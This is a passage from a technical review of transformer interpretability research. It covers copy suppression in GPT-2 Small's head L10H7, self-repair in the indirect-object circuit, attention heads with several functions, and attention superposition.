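| any other | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The divergence from the intact model is about 0.015 in the third column and 0.072 in the fourth, so copy suppression explains 1 − 0.015/0.072, or 79%. But the restricted head leaves the probability of "love" 0.06 too high, which is 40% of the 0.15 error without the head. The score is higher than the 60% reduction in this error because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in probability. So a score of 76.9% does not mean that the restricted head gets within 23% of the right probabilities.

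The real results were as follows.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Output side only | 81.1% |
| Attention side only | 95.2% |
| Both sides | 76.9% |
| Both sides, on the 1% of predictions where averaging the head changes the output most | 88.1% |

The output restriction removes more of the head's effect, though it also discards nearly everything the head could write. The description works best where the head has the largest effect, as we would expect if copy suppression is its main function and the rest of its behavior is mostly small adjustments.

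Copy suppression explains 82% if the measure is the net change in loss instead of KL divergence, but only 45% if it is the size of the change in loss at each token, whether up or down. Loss depends on the token that actually comes next, and if that token is improbable, the head can change the loss while hardly affecting the KL divergence. The squaring in the KL measure probably widens the gap too.

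McDougall and colleagues also applied the ablation to every other head in the last three layers. None scored as high as L10H7, but many scored above 50%. The ablation is therefore fairly permissive, and L10H7 would get part of its 76.9% even if it had a different role.

### What the description leaves out

The 95.2% figure for the attention side shows that the head acts mostly on strongly predicted words. The ablation reuses the head's own attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so the figure doesn't show that anyone can calculate how much the head will attend to each one. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

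They did try to calculate the attention from the description. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the query's input that represents a prediction of that token, then recalculated the attention scores. This version recovered 25%, which should be compared with 95.2% because they left the output side unchanged.

The figure rose to 61% when McDougall and colleagues also counted predictions of related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitted two adjustment numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In 57 of 6,000 test cases the result was still far from the intact model's, and in 39 of those the head had attended most to a capitalised word. They think the head is suppressing words that their calculation overlooks in these cases, rather than doing some other task.

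Some evidence supports this view. If the unexplained part of the query had a separate job, there should be prompts where it matters and the predicted-word part doesn't, but the two tend to matter on the same prompts. The researchers still don't know what information the unexplained part contains. The keys are not fully explained either. When the researchers kept only the information about which token is at an attended position, the head's attention to that position typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

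So the one-line description is much more accurate about what L10H7 writes than about what determines where it attends. The textbook account of induction heads has the same weakness.

### The indirect-object task

Researchers first noticed L10H7 in a study of one type of sentence, where it seemed to hurt the model's performance. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which one person hands something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name (here "John") from the logit of the right one. The score averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

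Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of three "name movers", L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

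The signal that steers the name movers away from "John" combines the name itself with the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the S-inhibition heads with activations from altered sentences. Position mattered more than twice as much as the name: the average score was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 if intact and −1 if inverted.

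Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attended to "Mary" but lowered its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they "hedge", so that the model's loss is lower when it is wrong. The task could not have revealed more, because the right answer is always a name from earlier in the sentence, so a head that suppresses copying always lowers the right answer's logit.

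Olsson and colleagues had also found heads that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, lower the logit of the token that should come next, the reverse of induction. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads that lowered the right answer's logit in both, those with a stronger effect in one task tended to have a stronger effect in the other. Copy suppression explains both results, because in each case earlier heads predict a token that already appears in the text and a later head lowers that token's logit.

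*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) supports this reading of the two heads in GPT-2 Small. Using a method that examines only weights, it classifies both as suppressing the names they attend to. Heads labelled "negative" can behave differently in other models. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a negative head in GPT-2 Medium appears to suppress the repeated name specifically. In the example that name is "John", so the head would help the model predict the correct name.

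### What happens when the name movers are gone

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the score fell by only 5%. The outputs of later heads changed in a way that made up for most of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

Copy suppression partly explains this. Without the name movers, the residual stream contains a much weaker prediction of "Mary", so L10H7 and L11H10 have little to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal these heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences about other people, L10H7 attended to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to "John", and L11H10 attended to both names equally.

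To work out how much this contributes, they measured each later component's direct contribution to the score before the ablation, *x*, and after it, *y*. The share of self-repair due to component *c* is

$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. They contribute by lowering "Mary" less than before.

Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which copy "Mary" more strongly when the name movers are removed. When name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less, whereas negative heads such as L10H7 attend to it more. Removing the "Mary" prediction from the name movers' output hardly affected most backup heads, so they must respond to some other part of that output. The negative heads also depended only partly on the prediction.

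In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later heads keep doing what they do in the intact model, rather than reacting to damage as the word "repair" suggests. They varied the strength of the signal from the two name movers in layer 9 about which name is right, instead of deleting those heads. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 favors neither name, and −1 is the signal from the same sentence with the names exchanged. As the dose falls, a head that always opposes the name movers should change steadily, while one that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump.

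Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded almost linearly, all in the direction that opposes the name movers. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, seven times the next largest, so reducing the dose from 1 to 0 raised its contribution to the score by about 0.89. L11H10's response was not linear at first, because L11H10 responds to the name movers largely through L10H7. When the researchers also controlled L10H7, L11H10's response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep.

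This is strong evidence that L10H7 opposes the name movers all the time. The slopes for the backup heads are small, between about −0.02 and −0.13, and the evidence covers ten heads on one task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the eight backups together contributed 0.57 to the score in the intact model and 1.68 after the ablation, although they describe these heads as dormant until the name movers fail. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, note that backup heads copy names in other kinds of text while the rest of the model is intact, so the term "backup" fits their role in this task better than their behavior in general.

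### How self-repair distorts measurements

Self-repair makes ablation a poor guide to how much a head contributes. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. If ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would think the head less than half as important as its direct output suggests. It isn't obvious which figure better measures the head's importance.

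Rushing and Nanda found this compensation, called self-repair, in several model families when they ablated single heads on general text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. Some of it came from the final normalisation step rather than from other heads. This step divides the residual stream by its size, and ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, which enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair on average.

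In the indirect-object task, ablation gives a misleading picture of each kind of head. Name movers look less important than they are, because other heads compensate when they are removed. Backup heads look nearly irrelevant, because the name movers are still active. L10H7 looks harmful, because the score rises without it.

Gong and colleagues show that a search can easily miss the backups. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the score from 2.57 to 2.29, but removing them together with the eight backups reduced it 1.9 times as much as the separate effects would suggest. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each mattered once the name movers were gone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. With the best of the usual methods, which are applied only to the intact model, the figure was 67%.

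A circuit can score better on a test of the whole circuit when these heads are left out. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup heads. The full circuit's average score differed from the model's by 0.46 and the simpler circuit's by only 0.1, so the less complete explanation was better by that measure alone. The researchers therefore also removed parts of each circuit and checked whether removing the same parts from the whole model had the same effect. The simpler circuit failed this test more easily, though searches for the worst case found large failures in both.

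Automated searches have had similar trouble. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports finding L10H7 and L11H10, which a widely used method called ACDC had missed.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is often manageable. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a serious underestimate may not change which ones a researcher includes, though heads near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly left out. L10H7 is also subject to self-repair, since L11H10 suppresses more when L10H7 suppresses less. McDougall and colleagues limited this problem by basing the 76.9% figure on L10H7's direct contribution to the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on loss.

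### Why training might produce such a head

Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair arises from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. They suggest that the head may keep the model from being overconfident. Unlike most heads, which concentrate probability on fewer tokens, L10H7 spreads it out and makes the model's probabilities match its accuracy more closely. The head may also have formed to correct early layers that copy too readily, in which case the better-matched probabilities would be a side effect.

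If the second explanation is right, copying should appear earlier in training than its suppression. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, observed that order in Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name in the indirect-object task only 31.7% of the time. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, "John" in the example, but the head that would later suppress "John" gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. This is only indirect evidence about L10H7, because the Pythia head lowers the score of the wrong name and L10H7 lowers the score of the right one.

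Copy suppression also occurs in larger models, but the heads responsible are weaker. McDougall and colleagues found such heads in Pythia models with up to 6 billion parameters and in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion. The strongest in Llama-2 had much smaller direct effects than L10H7, perhaps because models with more heads spread copy suppression across them. In the indirect-object task, the Llama-2 heads did not separate into some that promote the right name and others that suppress it.

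## Heads that do several jobs

Most heads, unlike L10H7, have names that describe their behaviour on one kind of prompt, and the same head may do something else elsewhere.

### Head 1.4 in a four-layer model

Kadem and Zheng cite an early example from 2023, head 1.4 of a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. A study of how this model completes the documentation of computer functions found that the head acted as a previous-token head in one part of the prompt and an induction head in another. Researchers then looked at what the head does across the model's training text.

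The researchers sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code and collected about 5 million rows of attention weights. A row contains the weights from one position to every position it can attend to. They defined a few simple behaviours and assigned a row to one only if it accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. A row with 90% of its weight on the last few tokens and 10% elsewhere would stay unclassified.

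Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour. Inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers at the start and end of a text, was second, and rows that fitted no definition were third. For two tokens that begin an indented line of code, one with three spaces and one with seven, about 87% of rows stayed unclassified. In many of these rows, the head attended from one indented line to an earlier line with a bigger indentation, a pattern that the researchers had not included in their list. The unclassified share was therefore large partly because the list was short.

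The researchers tested three behaviours by ablation to check whether the model uses what the head copies. For each, they generated prompts from a template that resembled code in the training data. At the position where the behaviour occurs, they forced the head to attend only to the opening marker, then counted how often the model still ranked the right next token first.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first: intact | Right token ranked first: ablated | Its average probability: intact | Its average probability: ablated |
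|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Ablating the previous-token behaviour changed the top prediction least often, but it caused the largest fall in the right token's probability, 0.47. The right token usually stayed in first place because it had started far ahead of the other tokens. In all three tests, ablating the head at any other position had little effect.

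The head therefore does at least three things that the model relies on. But the researchers designed each template to bring out one behaviour, so the results don't show how much each behaviour contributes on ordinary text.

The researchers could not explain how the head switches between jobs. In principle, it needs no separate switch, because the score for a pair of positions is a sum of many smaller matches between the query and the key. One match might be strong when a token follows an earlier copy of the current token, and another when a token is close by. Softmax gives most of the weight to the position with the highest total, so different matches can determine where the head attends in different contexts. The researchers suspect that training favours heads that do several jobs because this saves parameters.

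### Sparse autoencoder features

The classification of head 1.4 could find only behaviours that someone had already defined. A sparse autoencoder produces candidate behaviours without a predefined list. It is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of fixed directions, using only a few at a time.

Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 Small. The input, *z*, consists of the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, placed end to end before the multiplication by W_O. The autoencoder approximates it as

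$$z\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, and each *d_i* is a learned direction of length one, called a feature. The number *f_i* is the feature's activity, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

A feature is active on few inputs, so a researcher can read the texts where it is strongest and look for what they have in common. One feature in layer 9 is active in numbered lists and raises the logit of the next number. Kissane and colleagues sampled 30 features from each layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable.

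The autoencoder's reconstruction is not exact. When the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the reconstructed ones, the model kept between 76% and 99% of the benefit it gets from that layer, compared with setting those activations to zero. No feature represents what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so a list of features can omit part of what a head does.

### A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small

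A feature belongs to a whole layer, so Kissane and colleagues needed a way to link it to individual heads. They cut each direction into 12 slices, one for each head, and compared the lengths of the slices. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If a layer had three heads, with slices of length 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the first head's share would be 0.8/1.4, or 57%.

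For each of the model's 144 heads, one annotator examined the ten features with the highest shares and looked for common themes. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, and four had two clear themes. The remaining 118 were more mixed.

Head 8.1 is one of the 14, and all ten of its features involve prepositions. It appears to attend to an earlier "with" or "from" and raise the logit of the same word. All ten features of head 6.9, a known induction head, concern induction. The annotator mostly did not know which heads other researchers had studied, so agreement with their findings is some evidence that the method works.

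From the 14 candidates, Kissane and colleagues infer that more than 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. This figure includes the eight heads with minor exceptions. Counting those eight as doing only one job lowers it to 85%.

The autoencoder's features suggested that head 10.2 does two unrelated jobs. In text such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", it copies an earlier digit. At the end of a shortened web link, it raises the logits of fragments that could belong to the link's random-looking string of letters and digits. To check this without the autoencoder, the researchers wrote artificial prompts for each job and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets of prompts, ablating 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

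That is good evidence that 10.2 contributes to both tasks. But it comes from one head, chosen because its features looked mixed, so it doesn't confirm the labels of the other 129 heads outside the group of 14.

The ten-feature limit could make the survey miss a head's lesser jobs, because one prominent job might fill all ten places. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has a single job. They treat unrelated features as stronger evidence that it has several, but the autoencoder may have learned misleading features, or the annotator may have missed a common theme. The survey also favours features that belong mostly to one head, so it reveals little about behaviours that several heads share.

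The 90% figure also depends on many choices the annotator made about categories. An autoencoder tends to learn a separate induction feature for each predicted token, such as one for "board" and another for a hyphen, and someone who didn't know about induction might think these were unrelated. Head 5.10 is harder to classify. All ten of its features respond to the topic of a text and raise the logits of words related to that topic. The annotator classified the head as having several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say it could also count as a single "context" head. Examining more features would not settle which description is right.

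### A second job within a familiar task

Features can also reveal a second job within a task researchers have already studied closely. In the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 Small must choose "Mary" over "John", S-inhibition heads carry a signal about where the repeated name first occurred. The features suggested that this signal is narrower and records whether the name came before or after the word "and".

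Kissane and colleagues tested this by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". In one test, the replacement outputs came from prompts with different names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name still on the same side of "and". These preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. Outputs from prompts that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and" preserved just 43%. Other replacements preserved between 29% and 68%.

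They then traced how one S-inhibition head, 8.6, uses the signal. The signal changes how much a later name mover attends to the name after "and". It lowers that attention when the sentence begins "Mary and John" and raises it when the sentence begins "John and Mary". Both effects help the model choose "Mary", but the term "S-inhibition" describes only the first, where the model attends less to the repeated subject (S), "John". Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in these attention scores over 100 prompts, so this explanation is also incomplete.

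### Two descriptions of head L1H5

The survey marked head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small (L1H5) as one of the heads that might have only one job, but its short label for the head, "succession or pairs related behavior", still leaves out a lot. Succession means continuing a sequence, as from Monday to Tuesday.

A later study examined the head's attention on hundreds of sequences and described it with three rules:

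- A token attends to other tokens in the same category, so "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "Friday".
- A token does not attend to itself or to another copy of itself.
- If the text contains no other token from the category, the token attends to the opening marker.

The researchers tested these rules on shuffled lists such as "blue sad cat purple purple 24". For each token, they added up the attention that went where the rules predicted, took the negative logarithm of this total, and averaged the results. Perfect agreement would score 0, and a head that always put half its attention in the predicted places would score 0.69. L1H5 scored much lower than any other head in the model.

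The researchers applied mean ablation to each earlier component to find out what the head relies on. Only the token's starting vector and the first MLP mattered. Positional information and the output of the first layer's attention heads had almost no effect. They could therefore calculate a score for every pair of tokens directly from the weights. For "red", the highest scores went to "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", along with their capitalised forms, but not to "red", "Red" or "RED".

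It is odd for a head to prefer similar tokens but avoid identical ones, because a dot product between similar vectors usually grows as they become more alike. The researchers looked for the cause in the QK circuit's matrix. They found that its symmetric part, which scores "cat" against "dog" the same as "dog" against "cat", reproduces the behaviour without the rest. Such a matrix has directions *p_i*, called eigenvectors, each with a strength *λ_i*, called an eigenvalue. The score for tokens with vectors *x* and *y* is

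$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)(p_i\cdot y)$$

When a token attends to a copy of itself, the two brackets are equal, so their product is a square. A direction with a negative eigenvalue can then only lower the score.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first direction represents the category and has eigenvalue 1, and the second distinguishes animals from each other and has eigenvalue −1. If "cat" is (3, 1) and "dog" is (3, −1), "cat" scores 9 − 1 = 8 with itself and 9 + 1 = 10 with "dog". The category adds 9 to both scores, and the second direction makes "dog" the better match.

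In the real matrix, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues the researchers calculated were negative. This count alone is weak evidence, since about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix are negative too. The better evidence is that when the researchers shrank the negative eigenvalues or reversed their sign, tokens scored higher with themselves, while the grouping by category remained. In the example, multiplying the second eigenvalue by −0.5, which makes it 0.5, gives "cat" a score of 9.5 with itself and 8.5 with "dog".

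The survey's label fits "Monday" and "Tuesday", but it leaves out colours, animals and the head's other categories. It also leaves out that the head avoids identical tokens and falls back to the opening marker. A list of active features is poorly suited to showing what a head avoids, or what it does when it has nothing to add. The later study explains where the head attends, but does not test what it writes or how that affects the model's predictions.

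This case is also relevant to the 90% estimate. Someone who listed colours, months and verbs separately would conclude that L1H5 has many jobs, but one set of rules covers them all. Some of the survey's 118 mixed heads may also follow a general rule that nobody has found. That seems less likely for head 10.2, because copying a digit and guessing the random end of a link have little in common.

### Heads with several functions in larger models

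Heads in larger models could have narrower roles because there are more of them, or more jobs because larger models learn more. Kadem and Zheng write that heads appear to take on more functions as models grow, but *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* provides figures that suggest the opposite.

Its method tests heads for 20 relations in four categories: simple operations on words, factual knowledge, grammar and translation. For a pair such as France and Paris, it uses the head's OV circuit to calculate whether "Paris" would be among the tokens the head promotes most when it attends to "France". A head counts as having a relation if at least 15% of the relation's pairs pass. The method also looks for heads that suppress the second word of each pair.

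In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, 38% of the heads with at least one relation had relations from more than one category. The percentage was lower in larger models: 29% in Phi-2, 20% in two Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and 11% in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. But size may not be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama also had 11%. Perhaps Llama's percentages are low because its heads share some of their matrices in groups.

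These percentages don't estimate how many heads have several jobs, because a head with one listed relation and five unlisted ones counts as having a single category. The method also covers only what a head writes, so head 1.4's induction and previous-token behaviour might both count as copying. The figures are therefore weak evidence against Kadem and Zheng's claim, although their review gives no comparable measurements to support the claim.

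Ablation suggests that some heads do more than the 20 relations capture. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives, such as "big" into "bigger", reduced accuracy on that task from 91% to 20%. It also reduced accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that appeared to use few of the same heads. By contrast, removing the country-to-capital heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero but did not reduce accuracy on other tasks.

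Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similarly uneven result for reasoning tasks in *Cognitive Mirrors*, a study of six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the heads' outputs to identify which of eight functions a question required, such as finding information in the prompt (retrieval) or remembering a fact (recall). They then scored each head's importance for each function, so a head could rank highly for several.

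In Llama 3.1 8B, reducing the outputs of the retrieval heads almost to zero left only 8% of answers to retrieval questions close to the originals, while suppressing the same number of random heads left 85% close. Suppressing the retrieval heads also left just 33% of recall answers close to the originals, compared with 38% after suppressing the recall heads themselves. In Qwen3 8B, however, suppressing the retrieval heads harmed recall no more than suppressing random heads did.

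The Llama result could mean that many heads serve both functions. It could also mean that the recall questions also required the model to retrieve something, because each question came with earlier questions and answers in the prompt. An effect on two tasks shows that a set of heads matters to both, but not that any one head does two different things.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) changed where individual heads attend. They gave models sentences whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. For example, the English word "it" becomes "sie" in German if it refers to a door, because the German word for door is feminine. They forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word and measured whether the model picked the right translation more often.

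Researchers found heads in each of four models that improved accuracy when made to attend to different kinds of word, in different languages and for different kinds of ambiguity. They call these heads "general-purpose". Forcing head 6 in layer 18 of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM to attend to the relevant earlier word raised accuracy on German pronouns from 83.1% to 86.1%. Such tests show what a head could contribute if it attended to the right word, which may differ from what it normally does. Some heads that already attended strongly to a relevant word proved unimportant. Varying one such head's attention to that word between 1% and 99% had no significant effect on accuracy.

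Two studies of Mistral-7B appear to reach opposite conclusions about how specialised its heads are. In one, Oskin took a census of all 1,024 heads and divided each head's attention among twelve operations according to where it landed. The operations include attention to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 positions back and to earlier copies of the current token. The census left out attention sinks, which took about 60% of all attention. For the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of the remainder. By this measure, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

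The result depends on how finely the census divides attention. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads read almost entirely from nearby text. A head that always finds the subject of a verb would also look diffuse in the full census, because the subject might be two tokens back or forty. And an average over many positions doesn't distinguish a head that always spreads its attention from one that, like head 1.4, does different things in different contexts.

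In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) ran Mistral-7B on trivia questions and approximated each head's output with a few token directions from the unembedding matrix. Some heads had narrow themes. The leading tokens for one were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", and another head wrote mostly numbers.

The researchers also ranked heads by how well country names accounted for their output. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads' output clearly lowered the model's score on questions whose answer was a country, while the score on other questions fell more gradually. Reversing randomly chosen heads had no significant effect. But the researchers chose the top heads for their link to countries and tested them only on trivia, so these heads may have other functions in other kinds of text, such as computer code.

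The two sets of results are compatible, because a head can read information from many places in the text and still produce output about one subject. For example, a head whose output concerns months might attend to a date in the previous line, a season several sentences back or the name of a festival, so its attention would look diffuse even though its output looked specialised.

Ablation is harder to interpret when a head has several functions. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function is responsible. *Beyond Components* (2025) instead studies parts of a head separately, using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions, each with its own strength. In head 9.6, one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small, it finds one direction that separates kinds of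 meaning, another that tracks which entities are prominent, and a third that responds to the start of the sequence. It proposes building circuits from such directions instead of whole heads. Each direction still needs a description, and a description based on one task may be as incomplete as the label for L1H5.

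## Attention behaviours spread across several heads

Several heads can also share one job. This is called attention superposition, by analogy with neurons. A small network can represent more properties than it has neurons if each property is rare, because two properties that share neurons then seldom occur together and interfere. Similarly, a model has a fixed number of heads, while language probably contains many more patterns that require the model to move information, most of which are irrelevant at any one position. A model could therefore store more behaviours than it has heads by spreading each behaviour across several heads. A single head's attention would then mix parts of unrelated behaviours, and would look muddled to anyone who studied that head alone.

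Small artificial models can behave this way, but researchers have not yet confirmed a case in a real language model.

### Toy models of attention superposition

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the idea of attention behaviours spread across several heads, using one-layer models and skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram, the current token and a token somewhere earlier in the text together determine the next token. Examples are "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a single head can't handle both without errors.

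The researchers trained the models on random tokens in which some incompatible skip-trigrams of this kind occurred unusually often. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. They warned that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading.

Two months later, they had worked out how a simpler model with two heads solves the task. In terms of the "keep" example, head A always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the word that would follow if "keep" had occurred. Head B attends to "keep" if it is there and writes nothing. Otherwise, head B attends to the current token and cancels what head A wrote. With an invented effect of 5 on the logits, the result is:

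| Text | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep" earlier, now "in" | +5 for "mind" | nothing | +5 for "mind" |
| "keep" earlier, now "at" | +5 for "bay" | nothing | +5 for "bay" |
| no "keep", now "in" | +5 for "mind" | −5 for "mind" | 0 |

Two heads can handle a large number of skip-trigrams this way without any error, so the model is not storing more than the heads can hold. Trained models are less tidy, because their heads divide the skip-trigrams between them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* said the team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right description. A reader commenting on another toy model, *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, said more bluntly that researchers may not understand the algorithm the model is using.

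In that other toy model, the answer depends on which two of four signal tokens, 1 to 4, appear earlier in the text. One head attends to 2 if it's present, and otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head follows the reverse order. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which rules out a 2, and the second attends to 4, which rules out a 1. Each head raises the logits of all the answers that are still possible given the token it attends to, and only the right answer's logit is raised by both. Neither head's output explains much without the other's. But a single head with vectors of length four or more can also solve this task, so it doesn't have to be split across two heads.

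A third toy model, which Anthropic described in January 2024, does have to fit too many behaviours into too few heads. The researchers defined five behaviours, each with its own attention pattern *A_i* and OV circuit *W_i*, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The model learns a pair of numbers *m_i* for each behaviour, which are its shares in the two heads. It uses these shares to mix both the patterns and the OV circuits. With *X* for the residual stream, multiplying out gives

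$$\text{output}=\sum_{i,j}(m_i\cdot m_j)\,A_iXW_j$$

The terms with *i* = *j* are the behaviours themselves. The other terms are interference, because they combine one behaviour's attention pattern with another behaviour's OV circuit.

Suppose three behaviours are spread across two heads with the shares (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair of shares has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. When only the first behaviour is active, the model produces it at full strength, plus an error of −0.5 times the other two OV circuits' outputs for the same information. If those circuits respond to few properties, these outputs are usually zero. The model's last step also sets negative numbers to zero, which removes some of the remaining errors. The first head's attention pattern is *A*₁ − 0.5*A*₂ − 0.5*A*₃, which would be hard to recognise as any of the three.

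Anthropic found that superposition in a toy model mostly disappeared unless the OV circuits were sparse, meaning that they responded to few properties. The toy model was also given its attention patterns, whereas a real head has to calculate its own, using attention weights that can't be negative.

### Evidence from an 18-layer model

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary evidence of superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a separate network, a multitoken transcoder, to reproduce the effect of one layer using 100,000 features. Each feature detects something at an earlier position and moves it to a later one, using its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns. For example, one feature might use mostly head 3 with a little of head 7.

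For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also looked worse on inspection, and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

Jermyn and colleagues treated this as moderate evidence for superposition, but duplication among heads could explain part of the result. If three induction heads each copy the same word, one feature that spans all three describes them more compactly than three separate features, even though each head can be understood on its own.

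The team also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the values of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error.

The researchers first tried, without success, to replace an attention layer with a much wider one made of many simple heads, hoping that each would learn one behaviour. Some of these heads learned skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers had many design choices and no clear measure for comparing them, and they suspect that poor training was the main problem.

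A multitoken transcoder reuses the model's own attention patterns, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. The researchers tried to rebuild those patterns from pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key. Each query feature interacts only with its paired key feature. When each feature was a single direction, they struggled to make the reconstruction accurate without too many pairs being active at once. About 1,000 induction pairs accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many pairs the researchers added. Some of these pairs were more specific than standard induction. For example, one matched surnames, and another matched syllables beginning with C or K.

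### An attention score as a sum over pairs of features

Three months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, dropped the requirement that each feature have a single partner. Using features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, they calculated how much every pair of features adds to an attention score.

Leaving out the division by √*d_k*, a head's score for attending from position *i* to position *j* is

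$$s_{ij}=(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)=x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top},\qquad W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}$$

This score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two residual vectors when the other stays fixed. If either vector is a sum, the score is therefore the sum of the scores of its parts. Suppose the autoencoder describes *x_i* as features with directions *d_a* and strengths *f_a*, and *x_j* as features with directions *d_b* and strengths *g_b*. Then

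$$s_{ij}=\sum_a\sum_b f_a\,g_b\,(d_aW_{QK}d_b^{\top})+\text{remainder}$$

The remainder contains the terms that involve the autoencoder's constant vector or its reconstruction error. With these terms included, the sum is exact.

One of the paper's prompts mentions visits to an "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sue". The table shows how a head might compute the attention score from the last "Mary" to the earlier "Sue". The features are from the paper, but the numbers are invented. Each cell is the product of the two features' strengths, given in brackets, and the weight that the head's QK circuit gives the pair.

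| Features at the last "Mary" | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" (3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

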